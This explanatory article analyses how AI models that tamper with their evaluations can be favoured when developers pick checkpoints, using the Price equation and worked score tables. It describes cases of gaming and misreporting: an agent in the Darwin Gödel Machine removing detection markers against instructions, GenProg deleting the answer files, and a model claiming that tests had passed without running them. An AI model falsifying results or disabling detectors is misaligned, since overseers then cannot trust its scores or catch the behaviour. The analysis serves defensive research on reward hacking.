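# When evaluation tampering during training is inherited by the selected checkpoint

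## What is checkpoint selection, and how could a model alter the scores behind it?

Checkpoint selection means saving many versions of a machine-learning model during training and keeping the one that scores best on a test. This has long been routine because models do not improve steadily as they train, and the last version is often not the best. Selection becomes a safety question when the model can act on the computer that runs the test, because the model may be able to raise its score without getting better at the task.

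### Weights, runs and checkpoints

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the often billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and one training process from start to finish is called a run. Each run has settings, such as the step size, and a random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds end with different weights.

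A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in a run, which a developer can reload later to test or continue training. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) formalizes the selection problem for robot-control models. A run yields a sequence of checkpoints, and each has a true quality *J*, the probability that it completes its task in the real environment. Developers can only estimate *J* from trials, which on a physical robot take hours of work and can be unsafe. So they compute a score *S* that is easier to obtain, rank the checkpoints by it, and hope that *S* agrees with *J*. In one set of simulations, Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints per run, with ten training seeds on each of eight tasks, for a total of 960 checkpoints.

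For models that act, such as those that control robots or work as coding agents, a trial is an episode, which is one attempt at one task. After each episode, the developer's software is supposed to return the environment to its starting state. A held-out evaluation is a set of such tasks that the developer keeps out of training. The developer uses the results to help choose between candidates (any checkpoints under comparison), but never to update the weights. A model can do well on its training tasks by fitting their peculiarities, so the developer holds some tasks back to see how it does on others.

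Early stopping and sweeps are two common ways to select a checkpoint, and both choose the candidate with the highest score. With early stopping, the developer tests the model at intervals, ends the run when the held-out score stops rising, and keeps the best checkpoint so far. In a sweep, the developer launches many runs with different seeds or settings and compares the results.

### Two routes from a score to the final model

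Scores also do another job in training, and it is easy to run the two together.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, train language models to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The model makes eight attempts at each training task. A verifier, which is a program that inspects the result, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Their baseline algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then converts the rewards into "advantages":

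$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here *R* is the reward of attempt *i*, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The gradient update, the small step that changes the weights, then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. The method that Li and colleagues propose divides the advantage unevenly among an attempt's steps, but its sign still comes from this formula. If all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often; when Li and colleagues gave one of their starting models four attempts at each of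 1,376 tasks, the four results were identical on 61% of them.

A reward therefore changes the weights so that whatever the model did in a well-rewarded attempt becomes more likely. If the model interfered with the verifier in that attempt, it becomes more likely to do so again.

The held-out score does not change any weights. The developer uses it to pick one checkpoint and deletes or ignores the rest. Selection therefore cannot make a checkpoint more inclined to tamper, but it can keep one that already has the inclination and drop others that lack it. This means that protecting the training reward is not enough. Even if the training rewards were flawless, a model with some stray tendency to tamper could alter its held-out score and lead the developer to choose the wrong checkpoint.

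The reward used to train a model can be nearly useless for choosing among its checkpoints. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's control policy to balance on one leg, in a run that "emits hundreds of checkpoints". Once the policy had learned to follow the reference motions, the training reward flattened out and was essentially uncorrelated with how often the robot held a clean stance on the validation motions, which varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints. So the team ran every checkpoint through a separate benchmark, with simulated sensor noise and a different physics simulator from the one used for training, and selected the best. That checkpoint came from step 262,000 and was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward.

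Training and checkpoint selection are not always cleanly separated. A developer may use the same measure for both, and population-based training makes selection part of training by repeatedly replacing the worst-scoring learners in a group with copies of the best.

### Some selection rules from 2026

The simplest rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest score. Li and colleagues use success rate as the score, testing their checkpoints periodically on 54 to 65 validation tasks, depending on the model and the training data. They apply the rule to their own method and to every rival, so a method that deteriorates late in training can still enter the final comparison with an earlier, better checkpoint. They report results on a public benchmark that they do not use for selection.

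*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026) had far fewer candidates. Its model writes a drawing program to reproduce a picture, then gets a second try after the first program has run. The team compared six checkpoints on a development set of 150 examples: the starting model and the versions after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 training iterations. Taking the better of the two tries, step 100 produced a working drawing for 146 examples (97.33%) and step 125 for 143 (95.33%). Step 100 also did best on all four measures of visual likeness, and the team fixed the choice before running a separate final test of 945 examples. One of those four measures, RSim, was also the training reward, so a flaw in it could have affected the final model through both training and checkpoint selection.

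Some selection rules don't simply take the checkpoint with the highest score. In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small "editor" model that rewrites the harness, the program around a larger language model that governs its tools, prompts and working loop. On one benchmark of software bugs, they choose the editor checkpoint by its pass rate on 99 validation issues, after excluding checkpoints whose policy entropy has collapsed. Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over what to write next, and a value near zero means that it writes almost the same thing every time. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the larger model, the editor at step 60 had the highest pass rate, 52.5%, but its entropy had fallen to 0.066, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.59 for steps 10 to 50. The rule therefore excluded it, and step 10 was selected with a pass rate of 49.5%. On three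 other benchmarks they used the final checkpoint, and on a fourth the one at which they stopped training. If a run has a fixed length and its final checkpoint is always used, there is no selection score to inflate within the run.

Only three examples separated step 100 from step 125 in the drawing study, and only three issues separated step 60 from step 10 in the harness study. With margins this small, a model would not have to falsify much to change which checkpoint is selected.

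### Changing the measurement instead of the performance

Tampering here means changing the measurement instead of the performance, so *S* rises while *J* stays the same.

*S* and *J* can diverge for many reasons without any tampering. The score may be a bad one. When Kim and colleagues ranked checkpoints by the average squared error of their predictions on held-out demonstrations, the ranking had a mean correlation of −0.22 with actual task success, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.20. That is no better than ordering the checkpoints at random. A model can also satisfy a lax criterion. Zhou and colleagues tested eight general-purpose humanoid policies that other teams had released, and none held a clean one-legged stance on any of 90 motions. The strongest avoided falling on 81% of them by hopping or putting the other foot down. A benchmark that counted only falls would have passed those attempts,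 even with its instruments working as designed.

In coding tasks, tampering is harder to distinguish from other ways of gaming the tests. A program might recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without changing the tests, or it might rewrite the test file, and someone reading only the final score could not tell which had happened. The distinction matters less when choosing between checkpoints, since both methods inflate the score of the candidate that uses them, but tampering can also change the scores of other candidates.

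Whether a model can tamper with its scores depends on what it can access. A policy that only sends commands to a robot's joints has no obvious way to reach the software that scores it, but a coding agent might. Li and colleagues note that their agent's access to the verifier's scripts depends on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the terminal. Zhang and colleagues compute task outcomes outside the code that their editor writes, and on the coding benchmarks they run that code in a separate process from the scorer. They say this is meant to reduce the chances of manipulating the *training* reward, but the same separation would help protect a held-out score if the validation runs also use it. The five papers show how developers choose checkpoints and how much can depend on a difference of a few points, but nothing in them suggests that any model altered its own selection score.

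Two kinds of tampering have very different effects on that choice.

Own-score tampering raises only the score of the candidate that does it. Suppose a coding model is asked to repair a broken program and has permission to write to the results file that the grading software reads. It writes that all tests passed. The developer's software then wipes the environment and starts the next checkpoint from a fresh copy, so the tampering doesn't affect that checkpoint's score.

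The effect of lasting tampering remains after the episode and can change other candidates' scores. Suppose the same model instead alters the grading script, which sits in a folder that all evaluations share. The reset restores the task's files but not that folder, so every checkpoint the developer tests afterwards passes, including checkpoints that would never have touched the script.

Neither kind requires a model that wants the developer to select it. A checkpoint might write to the results file because its training rewarded passing marks, or because it treated the file as part of its task. It need not know that other checkpoints exist. The developer compares scores, so an altered score affects selection in the same way whatever the reason for the change. A model that understood the selection process and schemed to survive it would be a worrying special case.

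The effect does depend on which model's score the tampering raises. The harness study involves two models but selects only one of them. Every editor checkpoint passes its work to the same Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights never change. If Haiku falsified the result of a validation issue, the extra mark would go to whichever editor checkpoint the team was testing at that moment. The team might then keep that editor, even though its weights had falsified nothing, while Haiku stayed as it was. The altered grading script has a similar result with only one model, since one checkpoint tampers and others receive the higher scores. An inflated score can therefore decide which model a developer keeps without favouring the model that inflated it, so each case needs to be checked for whether the chosen weights are the ones that tampered.

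## When does an inflated score favour the weights that tampered?

An inflated score favours the weights that tampered when the candidates differ in their tendency to tamper, the inflated scores belong to the carriers (candidates whose weights dispose them to tamper), and the chosen weights keep the tendency afterwards. If any of these conditions is missing, a developer can still end up with a weak model, or even with a carrier, but the inflated score will not have made a carrier more likely.

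### An example with four candidates

Suppose a developer compares four checkpoints, A, B, C and D. Without tampering they would score 60, 62, 61 and 63, so the developer would keep D. But C is prone to own-score tampering, which adds 10 points to its score and nothing to the others'.

| Candidate | Score without tampering | Score if only C tampers | Score if all four tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 70 |
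| B | 62 | 62 | 72 |
| C | 61 | **71** | 71 |
| D | **63** | 63 | **73** |

Checkpoint C wins with a score of 71, but its real performance is 61, while D's is 63. The developer therefore gives up two points of real performance and also gets a model that falsifies results.

C would have won with any gain above two points, so ten was far more than necessary. Two points is also the gap between step 100 and step 125 in the drawing study. How large a gain a carrier needs depends on its score without tampering. If A were the carrier and gained only two points, it would reach 62 and lose to D, so a carrier can tamper in every evaluation and still never win.

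In the last column of the table, all four candidates tamper and gain the same amount. Their order doesn't change, so D still wins, as it would have if none had tampered. D is now a carrier, but so is every other candidate, so choosing a checkpoint at random would also have selected a carrier. A cruder kind of tampering might give every candidate 100 regardless of skill. The developer would then learn nothing about which checkpoint is best, but the tie would not favour carriers, because every candidate is one.

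It also matters which candidates get the extra points. If C had altered something that also affected the other candidates' scores, they might have gained as much as C, and D would have won again.

If the developer deploys C unchanged, C keeps its tendency to tamper. If the developer trains C further first, that training might weaken, remove or strengthen the tendency.

### The condition as an equation

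The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. George Price published it in *Selection and covariance* (1970). *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the equation compares two collections of things, which need not be alive. Here the first collection is the set of candidates, and the second is whatever the developer keeps, usually one model.

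Each candidate *i* has a share *qᵢ* of the first collection (a quarter each in the example). Its fitness *wᵢ* is its chance of being chosen, and *w̄* is the average fitness. Let *zᵢ* be 1 if the candidate is a carrier and 0 otherwise, so that the average of *z* is the prevalence *p*, the share of candidates that are carriers. Let *zᵢ′* be the value of *z* for the model the developer has after any further training if candidate *i* is chosen.

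Candidate *i* makes up an expected share *qᵢwᵢ/w̄* of what the developer keeps. The change in prevalence is therefore

$$\Delta p=\sum_i q_i\frac{w_i}{\bar w}z_i'-\sum_i q_i z_i$$

Writing *zᵢ′* as *zᵢ + Δzᵢ* and collecting the terms gives

$$\Delta p=\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w}-1\right)z_i+\sum_i q_i\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\Delta z_i$$

This is the Price equation in the notation of *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012). The first sum, the selection term, equals the covariance between fitness and the trait divided by average fitness, so it is positive when carriers of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The second sum is the transmission term, which Frank describes as covering everything beyond selection.

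The selection term becomes simpler for a yes/no trait. Non-carriers have *z* = 0 and drop out of the first sum. The carriers have a combined share *p* and an average chance *w₁*, so the sum comes to *p(w₁ − w̄)/w̄*. If *w₀* is the average chance of a non-carrier, then *w̄ = pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀*, and a line of algebra turns *w₁ − w̄* into *(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)*. The result is

$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)(w_1-w_0)}{\bar w}+T$$

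where *T* is the transmission term.

This formula contains all three parts of the condition. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is positive only if some candidates are carriers and others are not. The difference *w₁ − w₀* is positive only if carriers are more likely to be chosen. *T* represents whether the tendency survives whatever the developer does next.

In the example, one candidate in four is a carrier, so *p* = 0.25. C is certain to win, so *w₁* = 1, *w₀* = 0 and *w̄* = 0.25. The selection term is 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 / 0.25 = 0.75, which raises the prevalence from 25% to 100%. Because only one model is selected, a prevalence of 100% means that this model is certainly a carrier. In general, Δ*p* is the change in the probability that the developer ends up with a carrier. Gardner treats chance in the same way, by defining fitness as an expectation over all possible outcomes.

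#### When nobody tampers, or everybody does

If nobody tampers, *p* is 0, and if everybody tampers, 1 − *p* is 0. The selection term vanishes in both cases. It is also small when *p* is close to either end. Take a selection pressure of 10, meaning that a carrier is ten times as likely to be chosen as a non-carrier:

| Prevalence among the candidates | Probability that the chosen model is a carrier | Change in percentage points |
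|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | +8.2 |
| 50% | 90.9% | +40.9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 |

A developer may find that the chosen model tampers even though selection did little to cause it. In the bottom row, 99% of the candidates tampered, so selection raised the chance of choosing one that did by less than one percentage point. The cause is whatever made nearly all of them tamper, and a better selection rule would hardly help.

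The variation also has to exist among the candidates that the developer compares, which Gardner calls the arena of selection. Suppose every checkpoint of one run is a carrier and no checkpoint of another run is. Early stopping compares checkpoints within a run, so *p* is 1 in one comparison and 0 in the other, and the choice doesn't affect prevalence in either. If a sweep then compares the best checkpoint from each run, one is a carrier and the other isn't, so an inflated score can determine which is selected.

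#### Carriers can win for other reasons

The selection term measures an association, and carriers may have a better chance of being selected for reasons unrelated to tampering. For example, the more capable checkpoints might also be the ones that have found out how to tamper. They would then be selected often even if the developer corrected every score.

The effect of the tampering itself depends on which model would have won without it. On the honest scores in the example, D wins, *w₁* is 0 and *w₀* is one third. The selection term is then −0.25, and the probability that the chosen model is a carrier is 0. C's tampering raised that probability to 1. If C's honest score had been 64, the developer would have selected the same carrier whether or not C had falsified anything in that evaluation.

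#### What happens after the choice

If the developer reloads the chosen checkpoint and uses it unchanged, every Δ*zᵢ* is 0 and so is *T*. Suppose instead that the developer trains C further, and this removes the tendency to tamper in six cases out of ten. *T* is then −0.6, and the total change is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. The final model has a 40% chance of being a carrier, which is still higher than the 25% among the original candidates.

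*T* can also be positive, if later training rewards tampering and turns a non-carrier into a carrier. The equation separates the two ways a score can affect the final model. The selection term covers the choice between checkpoints, and *T* covers any later change to the weights.

#### How much the equation can tell us

Gardner and Frank both accept that the Price equation is an identity, which follows from its definitions and predicts nothing by itself. Some theorists think it is empty. Gardner recounts an objection by van Veelen and colleagues, who compared it to the footballer's advice that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent, which is always true but doesn't help anyone win. Gardner replies that a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game needs to hear exactly that.

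The critics are right that the equation doesn't specify how many checkpoints are carriers or how many points tampering adds to a score, and a developer can't make a forecast without those numbers. But the developer can use the equation to work out which numbers to look for. A demonstration that a model can raise its own score is evidence about *w₁*, but it doesn't establish whether the other candidates do the same or whether the tendency lasts. If the others do the same, or if the tendency doesn't last, the effect could be zero.

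The equation also covers only one round of selection. Frank points out that its abstract form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through repeated rounds. Population-based training selects many times, and the carriers face a different set of competitors after each round, so *w₁* and *w₀* have to be recalculated each time.

### A disposition or a lucky event

So far every candidate has been either a carrier or not. But language models act partly at random, so the same checkpoint may tamper in one episode and not in the next. The score the developer sees reflects what happened in that evaluation, while the weights retain only the disposition to tamper.

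How much a tampered score reveals about the disposition depends on how the rates vary. Imagine 1,000 candidates, of which 100 tamper in half of their evaluations and the other 900 in 1% of theirs. If each has one evaluation, the 100 frequent tamperers produce about 50 tampered scores and the other 900 produce about 9. The probability that a given tampered score comes from a frequent tamperer is

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.50}{0.10\times 0.50+0.90\times 0.01}=\frac{0.050}{0.059}\approx 0.85$$

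If the winning score was tampered with, the developer has most likely picked a candidate that tampers often, but there is a 15% chance that the winner almost never tampers and just happened to this time. On average, the winner will tamper in about 43% of its later evaluations, compared with 5.9% for a candidate picked at random.

If 1,000 candidates all tamper in 5.9% of their evaluations, they produce the same total of about 59 tampered scores, and one of those may well win. But the winner will still tamper in 5.9% of its evaluations, like the candidates it beat. Selection raises the tampering rate sevenfold in the first group and leaves it unchanged in this one, but a developer who only counted tampered scores could not tell the two groups apart.

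This is the Price equation again, with *z* now standing for a rate between 0 and 1. Gardner shows that the covariance between fitness and a trait equals the slope of fitness against the trait times the trait's variance. Without variance there is no selection, however steep the slope. If a candidate's chance of winning is proportional to how often it tampers, selection raises the average rate by the variance divided by the mean. In the mixed group that is 0.0216 / 0.059, or about 0.37, which accounts for the rise from 5.9% to 43%.

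The figure of 0.85 depends heavily on the 1%. If the other 900 candidates tampered in 10% of their evaluations, they would produce about 90 tampered scores to the frequent tamperers' 50, and the probability would drop to 0.36. (All these rates are made up for the illustration.)

Repeated tampering is stronger evidence that a model is disposed to tamper. If a candidate has two independent evaluations and tampers in both, the probability that it is a frequent tamperer rises from 0.85 to more than 0.99, because a model that tampers only 1% of the time would very rarely do so twice in a row. A held-out evaluation with many separately graded tasks provides some of this repetition. For example, a model that honestly passes 60 tasks out of 100 gains 20 points if it falsifies half of its 40 failures, but less than half a point on average if it falsifies one failure in a hundred. A single falsified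 task changes the score by only one point, so a large inflation points to a strong tendency to tamper.

That reasoning fails if one act can falsify every result. A model that tampers only once, by overwriting the results for all 100 tasks, gets the full benefit, so its final score is no more evidence of its disposition to tamper than a single draw would be.

### Choosing the best of more candidates

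If higher scores go with more tampering, choosing from more candidates should favour tampering more strongly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a similar result for a related problem. In consistency training, a model learns from its own outputs after some procedure has made them agree with one another or picked the best of them. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt and then trains on the one to which it assigned the highest average probability.

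Their Proposition 3.2 concerns the picking. Draw *k* outputs from a model for the same prompt, give each a score *S*, and keep the one with the highest score. Let *M* be 1 if an output is misaligned (harmful or dishonest in whatever way the study defines) and 0 otherwise. The important quantity is how likely an output with a given score is to be misaligned:

$$\eta(s)=P(M=1\mid S=s)$$

If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen output is at least as likely to be misaligned as one drawn at random, and this probability never falls as *k* grows. If η never rises with the score, both results reverse, so a larger *k* makes misalignment less likely or leaves it unchanged. The chosen output is strictly more likely to be misaligned than a random one only if η also rises somewhere within the range of scores that occur.

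The highest of *k* scores tends to be higher than a single score, and more so as *k* increases. The probability that the chosen output is misaligned is the average of η at the highest score, while for a random output it is the average of η at a single score. If η rises with the score, the chosen output is therefore more likely to be misaligned than a random one, and the difference grows with *k*.

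For checkpoints, each candidate is one draw, and η(*s*) is the share of carriers among candidates that score *s*. In the four-candidate example, η is 0 at 60, 62 and 63 and 1 at 71. Own-score tampering tends to produce a curve like this because it raises carriers' scores. But if the carriers are weak models that would score around 45 without tampering and 55 with it, while the non-carriers score 60 or more, then η is high around 55 and zero from 60 up. Comparing more candidates would then make a carrier less likely to be selected.

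#### What the experiments found

Africa and Mani mostly found no such slope. They tested seven consistency-training methods on 108 language models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, for instance by gaming tests or agreeing with users' wrong answers. When they sorted outputs by score, the rate of misalignment usually varied by less than 10 percentage points from one end to the other. In one case it ranged from 47% to 56%.

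The effect also did not grow steadily with *k*. On one model with a habit of gaming tests, they tried three methods with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 outputs per prompt. When the model graded its own answers, the bad behaviour decreased most at *k* = 1, where there is only one output to pick, and did not change at *k* = 8. When a separate model ranked the answers, the behaviour decreased at *k* = 1, increased at 2 and 4, and decreased again at 8 and 16. They conclude that most of the change came from training the model on its own outputs, regardless of which outputs the procedure picked.

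Sycophancy, or agreement with users' wrong answers, was a partial exception. Training on one unselected answer per prompt barely changed it (−0.7 points), while four of the five methods that produce new training answers raised it by between 4.2 and 7.8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selection contribute. The evidence for the *k*-candidate mechanism in particular is weaker, because only two of the five methods in the main experiments keep the highest-scoring of several answers, and one of those raised sycophancy by 4.2 points while the other lowered it by 1.7.

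These flat curves are weak evidence about tampering. The scores were a model's own probabilities or the ratings of a separate ranking model, and an answer could not change how the software computed them, so there was no strong reason for bad answers to score higher. In own-score tampering, the bad behaviour itself raises the score. The experiments do show that a slope has to be measured, because choosing the top of *k* did not reliably make these models worse, even though every one of them had some bad behaviour to start with.

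#### Checkpoints are not independent draws

The proof also assumes that the *k* outputs are independent draws from one model. Checkpoints from one run don't meet this assumption, because each starts from the weights of the one before. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore have nearly the same weights, and if one is a carrier, the next probably is too.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one run in ten produces carriers, and that every checkpoint in such a run is a carrier. Across all runs, higher scores go with more tampering, so η rises as the proposition requires. But a developer who trains one run and picks the best of its 50 checkpoints gets a carrier with probability 10%, the same as with one checkpoint, because the 50 are either all carriers or all non-carriers.

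The proof assumes that once you know a candidate's score, the other candidates' scores give no further information about whether it is misaligned. This fails for checkpoints from one run, because a checkpoint becomes more suspect if its neighbours all have suspiciously high scores. Africa and Mani suggest a similar problem in their own setting, where answers to the same prompt may be too alike to count as independent. This could be one reason why the results for larger values of *k* did not match predictions.

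Runs with different seeds usually share a starting model and most of their training data, but they are still closer to independent draws than checkpoints from a single run are. The proposition therefore applies better to a sweep than to early stopping.

### A tampered score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In at least one published case, a candidate got the best score by interfering with its measurement, and new candidates inherited from earlier ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that improves coding agents by letting them rewrite themselves. Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, such as its tools and working procedure. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it edit its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit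 code.

A higher score leads to more descendants. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives the rule by which the system picks a parent. The probability is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(10(s-0.5))}{1+c}$$

where *s* is the agent's score, *c* is the number of children that it already has, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has any children yet. Having one child already halves the chance, so the system does not keep returning to the same few agents.

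In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the share of coding tasks solved as the score. The tampering happened in a separate case study, which tested whether the system could find a way to stop the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from making up tool results. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one instance it reported that a set of tests had passed when it had never run them.

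Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use and up to one more for using real tools throughout, so a perfect average was 2.0. To detect invented tool use, the agent's code placed special markers in the log whenever it really called a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

The team ran the system for 150 iterations. One agent, node 96, scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the run, without tampering. Its ancestors had first improved the logging and then tried various remedies, such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. Another agent, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers from the logging, against an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The detector then had nothing to find, although the model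 was still inventing tool results.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents while the agents modified themselves, but this evidently did not prevent the cheating at node 114. They write that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the functions visible, but they give no rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A rule that kept the highest score would have chosen node 114 over the honest node 96, and the case clearly meets most of the three-part condition. The two agents differed because only node 114 had the altered logging. That logging inflated node 114's own score and no other agent's. Any child of node 114 would start from a copy of its code, so the markers would stay missing unless a later edit restored them.

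But in this run the agents inherited code, and selection acted on the variation in that code. The language model's weights were frozen, and every agent used the same model to modify itself. If those weights had some tendency to tamper with a detector, node 96 had it as much as node 114 did. In terms of the Price equation, the prevalence of any trait of the weights was either 0 or 1 throughout, and 150 iterations of selection could not change it.

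Such traits can last. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that contamination in the code and prompts of self-modifying agents often persisted in later generations, even when those generations evolved on clean benchmarks.

Tampering also persists differently in code and in weights. The agent that produced node 114 had to interfere with the markers only once, because the altered code then took effect in every evaluation. A checkpoint's changes to an evaluation are lost if the developer's software properly restores its environment after each episode, so its weights have to lead it to tamper again each time.

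## Why does tampering that outlasts an episode weaken that selection?

If a change to the evaluation persists after the episode's reset, it can also raise the scores of candidates that never tampered. The candidate that made the change then has a smaller advantage, or none. The scores are still wrong, so the developer may choose badly.

### A program that deleted the answers

A clear case comes from automated program repair, years before anyone used language models as coding agents. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes GenProg, which evolves patches for C programs that fail their tests. It makes variants of a faulty program, tests them, and gives higher-scoring variants more offspring.

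*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs and simulated creatures. In one, GenProg scored each variant by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although a manual check showed that they were still broken. One variant had deleted all the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers.

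The story probably comes from people close to the work, since Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, two of GenProg's developers, are among the collection's many co-authors. It may have first appeared in the part on mistakes in Weimer's keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). But Lehman and colleagues tell it in a few sentences and don't say how many variants benefited or which had offspring.

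Even so, we can infer from the account that the variant which deleted the files was no more likely to have offspring than its peers, because they all got the same perfect score. Once the files were gone, a descendant could also lose the deletion code without losing any points.

In another GenProg anecdote, researchers asked GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, and their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests were intact, so this wasn't tampering, but only programs that returned the empty list benefited from it. Selection could therefore spread this behavior through the population, while it gave the deletion code no such advantage.

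### The four candidates again

The four checkpoints from the earlier example can show how the advantage shrinks. C is again the only carrier, and its tampering adds 10 points. Suppose the developer tests the checkpoints in alphabetical order and none descends from another (the next section drops the second assumption).

| Candidate | Honest score | Only C gains | All four gain | Only C and later candidates gain | All four reach 100 |
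|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 100 |
| B | 62 | 62 | 72 | 62 | 100 |
| C | 61 | **71** | 71 | 71 | 100 |
| D | **63** | 63 | **73** | **73** | 100 |

#### Everyone gains the same amount

If the developer first collects all four candidates' answers and then grades them with a script that C has altered, the tampering might raise every candidate's score, including those of the three that didn't tamper. D is still one point ahead of B and wins, as it would have with honest scores.

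The tampering doesn't change the selection term of the Price equation either. C carries the tendency to tamper but doesn't benefit from it, because its chance of being chosen is 0 with or without the tampering. The term is therefore −0.25 in both cases.

#### Only later candidates gain

If the developer grades each candidate as soon as it finishes, A and B already have their scores when C alters the script. C and D gain 10 points each, and D wins with 73. D did not tamper, and gained the points only because it was graded after C altered the script.

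The winner depends on the order of testing. C wins if the developer tests it after both B and D, because then neither of them gains. D wins if the developer tests it after C. If the order is D, C, B, then B wins with 72 points to C's 71 and D's 63. A's position doesn't matter, because even 70 points are too few to win. If every order is equally likely, C wins a third of the time, D half the time and B the remaining sixth.

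The developer therefore selects a carrier 33% of the time, compared with 0% if scores were honest and 100% if tampering raised only C's score. Carriers make up 25% of the candidates, so selection now adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of getting one, compared with 75 when only C's score rose.

Some advantage remains because C always receives the inflation and the others receive it only if they come later. The size of this advantage can be worked out for larger groups too. Suppose there are *n* equally able candidates in random order, with one carrier among them, and that everyone who gains does so by the same large amount. If *j* candidates gain, including the carrier, the best of those *j* wins, and the carrier has a 1/*j* chance of being the best. The number *j* is equally likely to be anything from 1 to *n*, so the carrier's chance of winning is

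$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1n\right)$$

With 10 candidates, the carrier's chance of winning is 29%, compared with 10% if nobody tampered. With 50, it is 9%, compared with 2%. If the carrier instead tampered with its own score by the same amount, it would be certain to win in both groups.

This assumes that C's change takes effect in time to raise C's own score. If the developer has already recorded that score, C stays at 61 and can't win, whatever order the candidates are evaluated in. The tampering can then help only later candidates.

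#### Everyone reaches the ceiling

In the last column, as in GenProg, the tampering gives every candidate a perfect score, so the choice depends on the developer's rule for breaking ties. A rule that keeps the first candidate picks A, one that keeps the last picks D, and a random draw picks C with probability 25%, the same as any other candidate. With a random draw, the chosen model's expected real performance is 61.5, the average of the four. Without tampering, the developer would have chosen D, whose real performance is 63.

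A tie can also restore the carrier's advantage. Suppose C's change gives a perfect score only to C and the candidates after it, so that the scores are 60, 62, 100 and 100. If the selection software replaces its current best checkpoint only when a later one scores strictly higher, it will keep C, the first checkpoint to tamper, because D can't beat 100. Early stopping makes this worse, because the score can't rise any further and the developer may end the run soon after C.

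#### How much of the gain the others share

Between own-score tampering and a fully shared gain there is a range of partial cases. A changed script might affect all of C's tasks but only some of D's, for example. Let C's tampering add *g* points to its own score and *sg* points to D's, where *s* is the fraction that D shares. C beats D if 61 + *g* is greater than 63 + *sg*, or

$$(1-s)g>2$$

With a gain of 10 points, C still wins as long as D gets less than 80% of that gain. When scores are this close, a lasting change affects the outcome unless it helps the others almost as much as the tamperer.

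The fraction can also be negative, if the change harms the others. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program, which its developers had evolved, won many games by immediately placing a mark extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the mark, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A checkpoint that damaged the evaluation for every later checkpoint would have a similar advantage over them. A lasting change therefore weakens the selection only if it helps the other candidates.

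### The scores are still wrong

When D wins with 73 points, the developer has the best of the four models but overestimates it by ten points. If the developer requires 70 points for release, D passes when it should have failed.

The developer can also choose the wrong model without choosing a carrier. This happens when the order is D, C, B. B never tampered and D is better, but B wins by 72 points to 63. Finding and discarding the carrier, C, doesn't change either score. If C had tampered only with its own score, discarding it would have been enough, because the remaining scores would have been untampered and D would have led. After lasting tampering, the developer has to re-score every candidate that the change could have affected.

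Testing the winner's behaviour for a tendency to tamper would also miss this. B has no such tendency, so it would pass the test and keep its inflated score.

### Shared rewards in gradient training

Something similar happens in training when an algorithm compares rewards within a group, as GRPO does by subtracting the group's average. If tampering adds the same amount *c* to every reward, the average also rises by *c*, while the standard deviation σ stays the same:

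$$\frac{(R_i+c)-(\mu+c)}{\sigma+\epsilon}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}=A_i$$

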